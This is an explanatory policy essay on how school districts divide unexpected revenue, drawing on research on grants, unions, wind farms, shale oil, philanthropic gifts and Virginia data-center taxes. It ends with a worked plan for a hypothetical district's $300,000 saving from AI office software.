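The staffing figures are good evidence that schools spend money on new posts, but they don't show that the posts were wasted. Schools spend most of their money on staff, so the gains that Jackson and Mackevicius measured probably came largely from hiring staff or paying them more. To show that pupils would be better off without the added posts, critics would need evidence that recent hires have done less good than earlier ones. That may be true of some jobs, and a district could check by asking what each new position is supposed to change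 and reviewing after a year or two whether it has.

Many districts are now more likely to cut posts than add them. In RAND's *Shrinking Budgets, Fewer Students*, 54 percent of district leaders listed budget shortfalls among their top three concerns in 2026, up from 33 percent a year earlier. For a district in that position, $300,000 would keep three teachers it would otherwise lay off. That is a good use of the money if the district has enough pupils to fill their classes, but if enrollment is still falling, it may only postpone the layoffs.

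## What districts do with unexpected money, and a worked allocation

A school board with an extra $300,000 can hire staff, raise pay or lower taxes. Districts often keep much more of their unexpected money than standard economic theory predicts. Under that theory, they would return most of it to taxpayers.

### The flypaper effect

The theory treats a fixed grant to a town's schools as if it were extra income for the town's residents. Suppose residents earn a total of Y, the schools get a grant of G, and the town divides the money between school spending, E, and everything else, C:

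C + E = Y + G

What the town can buy depends only on the sum of residents' income (Y) and the grant (G), so a dollar of grant money should raise school spending by as much as an extra dollar of income does. If residents would put 5 cents of each extra dollar they earned into schools, a $300,000 grant should raise school spending by $15,000 and lower taxes by the other $285,000.

Many studies find that grants raise public spending by much more than an equal increase in private income does. Economists call this the *flypaper effect*, because the money sticks where it lands. Brunner, Hyman and Ju write in *School Finance Reforms, Teachers' Unions, and the Allocation of School Resources* that findings vary widely. Early research on state school-finance reforms found that districts spent 50 to 65 cents of each extra dollar of state aid. Some studies of other grants found that nearly all of the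 money went to additional spending, while others found that almost none did.

Part of the flypaper effect may be a research error. If a state adds a dollar for every dollar a district spends, schooling becomes half price, and the theory predicts more spending. A study that treats such a grant as a fixed sum will show a flypaper effect where there is none. The effect may also occur because voters don't know about a grant, or because groups lobby for more school spending.

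Districts could keep an even larger share of AI savings than they do of grants. State aid appears in public budgets, but few residents will notice that a district has closed six office posts, and the board can keep the money by leaving the levy unchanged.

### How unions change the division

Brunner and colleagues tested the lobbying explanation with data on 9,177 districts in 42 states from 1986 to 2008. They used the timing of state reforms to separate the effect of extra aid from other changes. They also ranked states by the strength of their teachers' unions, using measures such as membership, political activity and bargaining rights. The table compares a state at the 25th percentile of union strength with one at the 75th.

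| Effect of $1,000 more state aid per pupil | Weaker unions | Stronger unions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in local revenue per pupil, mostly property tax | $431 | $91 |
| Rise in operating spending per pupil | $398 | $641 |
| Rise in a starting teacher's yearly pay | $60 | $696 |
| Fall in the number of pupils per teacher | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The $91 and $60 estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the pay figures come from a much smaller sample than the others. Still, districts with weaker unions clearly gave more of the aid back to taxpayers and spent much of the rest on hiring, while those with stronger unions kept nearly all of it and put more into pay. Where unions were weakest, districts cut local taxes by about 80 cents for each dollar of aid.

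Pupils seem to have gained from the money that stayed in school budgets. Ten years after a reform, test scores in low-income districts had risen by 0.16 standard deviations in states with strong unions and 0.08 in states with weak ones.

States with strong unions are also richer and more urban, so they might have spent more on schools anyway. The researchers got similar results when they compared districts near state borders and when they adjusted for income and voting. This makes it more likely that unions caused the difference, but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

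At these rates, the invented district would return about $129,000 of its $300,000 in the state with weaker unions and $27,000 in the state with stronger ones. It might well return less, because the reforms typically brought $500 to $1,000 a pupil and the AI saving is only $30. A board may not think $30 a pupil is worth changing the tax rate for.

### Wind farms and oil wells

A new wind farm gives a rural district more property to tax without bringing many new pupils or jobs. Brunner, Hoen and Hyman (2022), in *School district revenue shocks, resource allocations, and student achievement*, studied 11,124 districts from 1995 to 2016, of which 724 got a wind farm. They compared changes in those districts after the turbines arrived with changes in other districts in the same state.

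Local revenue rose by about $870 per pupil, or 15 percent. But districts raised spending on daily operations by only about $120 per pupil, or 1 percent, and on buildings and equipment by about $370, or 28 percent. Class sizes and teachers' pay barely changed. Test scores barely changed either, even in the districts that gained the most.

State rules explain much of this choice. Many states reduce a district's aid if it uses new local revenue for operations, but not if it uses the money for construction. Outside Texas, districts in the states with the strictest rules put about 11 cents of each extra dollar of local revenue into operations, compared with 47 cents in the other states. The study therefore doesn't show that districts prefer buildings to teachers, or that more teachers wouldn't have helped. In Berkeley Lab's *Study Sheds Light on Wind Energy Taxes and Schools*, Brunner says that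 better results would require tax policies that direct more of the revenue toward hiring.

State rules affected tax relief too. Illinois districts cut their tax rates after a wind farm opened. In Texas, the state takes back much of the extra operating revenue but lets districts keep what they use to repay construction debt. Districts there borrowed to build, and their tax rates rose slightly.

The Texas oil boom had a worse result. *How Local Economic Conditions Affect School Finances, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement* (Marchand and Weber, 2019) follows Texas districts from 2001 to 2014, comparing those above oil-bearing shale with those outside any shale formation. It uses shale depth to predict how much each district would gain, since deeper shale usually has more productive wells and a school board can't change its geology.

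The boom tripled the average shale district's tax base and raised private-sector wages by almost 20 percent. Districts lowered their tax rates, but they also borrowed and spent more, mainly on buildings and debt payments. None of the extra spending went to teachers. More teachers left, inexperienced ones replaced them, and the share of pupils passing state tests fell compared with districts that had no shale.

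The loss of teachers fits the Baumol effect. The shale districts could have used their windfall to help pay for raises, but they spent it on other things. If AI raises wages near a school district, the board may need its savings just to keep the teachers it has. But closing six office posts doesn't raise local wages by itself, so the Texas result doesn't mean a district should always put its savings into pay.

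### Gifts with no conditions

In 2022, the billionaire MacKenzie Scott gave money to more than a dozen school districts that hadn't applied for it, and let them spend it however they liked. Chalkbeat's *'We just hit the lottery'* reported gifts totaling at least $159 million to the ten districts that disclosed their amounts. Chicago received $25 million, and Detroit and Fresno received $20 million each.

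Marguerite Roza, director of the Edunomics Lab, described how districts used their money from MacKenzie Scott in *Some School Districts Won the MacKenzie Scott Jackpot. What Happened Next?* (Education Next, January 2026). About a third of the districts made a thoughtful plan and followed it. Tacoma, Washington, is spending its $18 million over ten years on after-school activities and job programs for students.

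Another third made plans but then used what was left of the money to fill holes in their budgets. Cleveland's superintendent overspent so badly that the next superintendent had little choice but to do this. The last third hadn't spent the money after three years. Escondido, California, left its gift unused for two years, and auditors cited the district for holding excessive reserves.

Roza's article is a review of cases with no comparison group. Each third contains only about five districts, and Roza decided which district belonged in which group. Covering a budget shortfall isn't always a waste, since the alternative may have been layoffs. Still, the cases show how easily a plan can fail when the rest of the budget is in trouble. They also give a board reason to write its plan down, because all but two of the superintendents who received the gifts have left.

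Scott's gifts, at roughly $100 to more than $1,000 per student, were also much larger than the invented district's saving. But they came only once, while the AI saving should recur as long as the software works and the posts stay closed.

### Data centers in Loudoun County

The closest thing to an AI windfall for schools so far is property tax from data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, claims the world's highest concentration of them. Virginia school boards can't levy taxes, so the county collects the money and decides how much to give the schools.

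Data centers are expected to bring Loudoun $1.3 billion in tax revenue this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts their share of the county's tax revenue at nearly 40 percent. The *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) from the Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, puts it at 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of their latest increase.

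The county has used the money for both tax cuts and services. It lowered its property tax rate from $1.285 per $100 of value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. The lower rate saves the owner of an average $735,800 home about $3,531 a year, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the county's economic development director.

That figure exaggerates the cut in tax bills because it applies the old rate to today's house prices. If a house doubles in value while the tax rate halves, the owner pays the same as before. Under the county's fiscal 2027 budget, the rate stays at $0.805 but the average homeowner's bill rises by about $141, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. The budget also gives the schools the full $105 million increase they requested, bringing their operating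 budget to $2.1 billion. Some of that money would have come without data centers, since Loudoun was already growing.

The revenue is less secure than tax on houses because much of it comes from taxing computers, which lose value quickly. Loudoun taxes this equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. If the assessed value of a data center's servers falls from $100 million to $50 million, the yearly tax on them drops from $4.15 million to about $2.1 million. To collect the same amount, the county has to keep approving new data centers or wait for owners to replace old equipment. Many residents now oppose new data centers, and since March 2025 each new one has needed special approval.

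The county has also had trouble forecasting the money. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reports that the county overestimated one year's revenue when owners upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, then underestimated the next year's. Loudoun set up a reserve for such errors in 2023, and the budget proposed for fiscal 2026 would have put $47.7 million into it (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). A 10 percent fall in data center revenue would cost the county $130 million a year, more than the schools' latest increase.

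Loudoun Coalition describes a plan to use "excess" data center revenue to pay for construction instead of borrowing, so that the county doesn't become more dependent on that revenue. This makes sense for money that may not last, because if the revenue falls, the county can cut construction more easily than teachers' salaries.

Two other Virginia counties have made different choices. Louisa County officials considered a one-year rebate of 15 percent on personal property tax but chose a lasting cut of about the same size, which is better for taxpayers but riskier for the budget. Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* quotes an official who says a rebate doesn't necessarily continue from year to year, while a lower rate does unless the board raises it.

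Prince William County shares its revenue with its schools under an agreement. Its budget for fiscal 2027 lowers the tax rate on homes, raises the rate on computer equipment, and gives the schools $123.5 million more, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. But the schools nearly got $31 million less than the agreement called for. Supervisors restored the money only after the school division protested, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026).

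### When a tax exemption comes first

A district can host a valuable industry and get almost nothing from it. During the period of the wind study, Kansas exempted wind farms from property tax for life. Some owners made voluntary payments to counties, but school districts usually received little or nothing, so Brunner and colleagues left Kansas out of their main analysis.

Virginia lets localities tax data center equipment but exempts qualifying purchases of it from sales tax. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* says the exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. That figure probably overstates what the state would gain by ending the exemption, because some companies would have built elsewhere without it.

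Even so, the sales tax exemption affects which schools gain. Loudoun keeps the property tax from its data centers, while the whole state gives up sales tax revenue, part of which would have gone to schools. A Virginia district without data centers therefore shares the lost revenue but gets none of the property tax. In June 2026, the state approved a tax on data centers' electricity but kept the exemption (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

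### Dividing the $300,000

The invented district saves $300,000 by closing six office posts, after paying $120,000 for AI licenses. That money could pay for three teachers at $100,000 each, $300 for each of the district's 1,000 staff, or, if state law allowed it, a $25 credit for each of 12,000 homeowner households. An ordinary tax cut would give those households only half as much on average.

The board's options change if something goes wrong:

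| Situation | Money available | Teachers | Per household | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $300,000 a year | 3 | $25 a year | $300 a year |
| License price doubles | $180,000 a year | 1, with $80,000 left over | $15 a year | $180 a year |
| Saving lasts one year | $300,000 once | 3 for a year, or 1 for three years | $25 once | $300 once |
| District already has a $500,000 deficit | None | No new ones, but up to 3 fewer layoffs | $0 | $0 |

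If the saving lasts only a year, hiring three permanent teachers leaves the district $300,000 short the next year. A rebate, a one-time bonus, or a year of tutoring for 200 pupils at $1,500 each wouldn't create that problem. The district could also spread the money over several years, as Tacoma did.

If the license price doubles to $240,000, a district that has already hired three teachers is $120,000 short every year. A price rise that large is unlikely while a rival sells equally good software for $120,000. Staying would cost the district an extra $360,000 over a three-year contract, so it would make sense only if switching cost at least that much. But the rival might raise its price too, so the board should know in advance what it would cut.

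If the district has a $500,000 deficit, the saving reduces it to $200,000. The board could still send each household $25, but it would then have to cut another $300,000 from somewhere else. If the deficit recurs every year, a lasting saving can help close it, but a one-year saving only postpones the cuts.

If the district has no deficit, it could divide the money by how certain it is. The first $180,000 would still be there if the license price doubled, so the board could use it to tutor 120 pupils every year. The board could pay half of the less certain $120,000 as a yearly bonus to the office staff who use the software. If there are 20 of them, each would get $3,000, which is a good reason to make the software work. The other $60,000 could go into a reserve each year until it holds $120,000, enough to cover a doubled license price for a year while the district looks for another supplier.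 After that, the board could spend the $60,000 on more tutoring or give taxpayers a credit.

This split favors pupils because a small sum probably does more for children who are behind than it would divided among thousands of households. A board that cares more about taxpayers could give them the $180,000 instead, or $15 per household. The office workers might object that they could lose their bonus if the supplier raised its price, and ask for a smaller guaranteed sum.

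If the district closes posts only as people leave, the full division would have to wait until the third year.

### A procedure for the board

The board should first confirm how much cash the software has saved. The finance office can compare actual payroll with what the district would have spent without the software, then subtract licenses, training and any state aid the district loses. It shouldn't use the supplier's estimate of hours saved. If falling enrollment would have closed two of the six posts anyway, AI accounts for only $280,000 of the payroll savings, or $160,000 after paying for the licenses. The district still has the other $140,000, but it shouldn't count that money when it decides whether to renew the software or how large a bonus to pay.

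Next, the board should separate one-time from ongoing money. Arlington County, Virginia, does this when it announces its transfer to schools, which for fiscal 2027 is $655.4 million, with $654.3 million ongoing and $1.1 million one-time. Only ongoing money should fund salaries and permanent tax cuts, while one-time money can pay for repairs, rebates or bonuses.

The board should then publish the split in dollars before it votes on the budget, so that residents and staff can object in time to change it. Prince William's experience suggests that publishing an agreement won't prevent a fight over the money. But the schools there could point to a specific promise and say how much the proposed cut would take from them.

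Finally, the board should review the split every year, before the deadline for renewing the license. It needs to know whether the posts are still closed, what the supplier will charge next year, and whether the tutored pupils are catching up. Each use of the money should have an end date, so that it stops unless the board votes to continue it. The finance office can do most of this during its normal budget work, and hiring a consultant for $30,000 would use a tenth of the saving.
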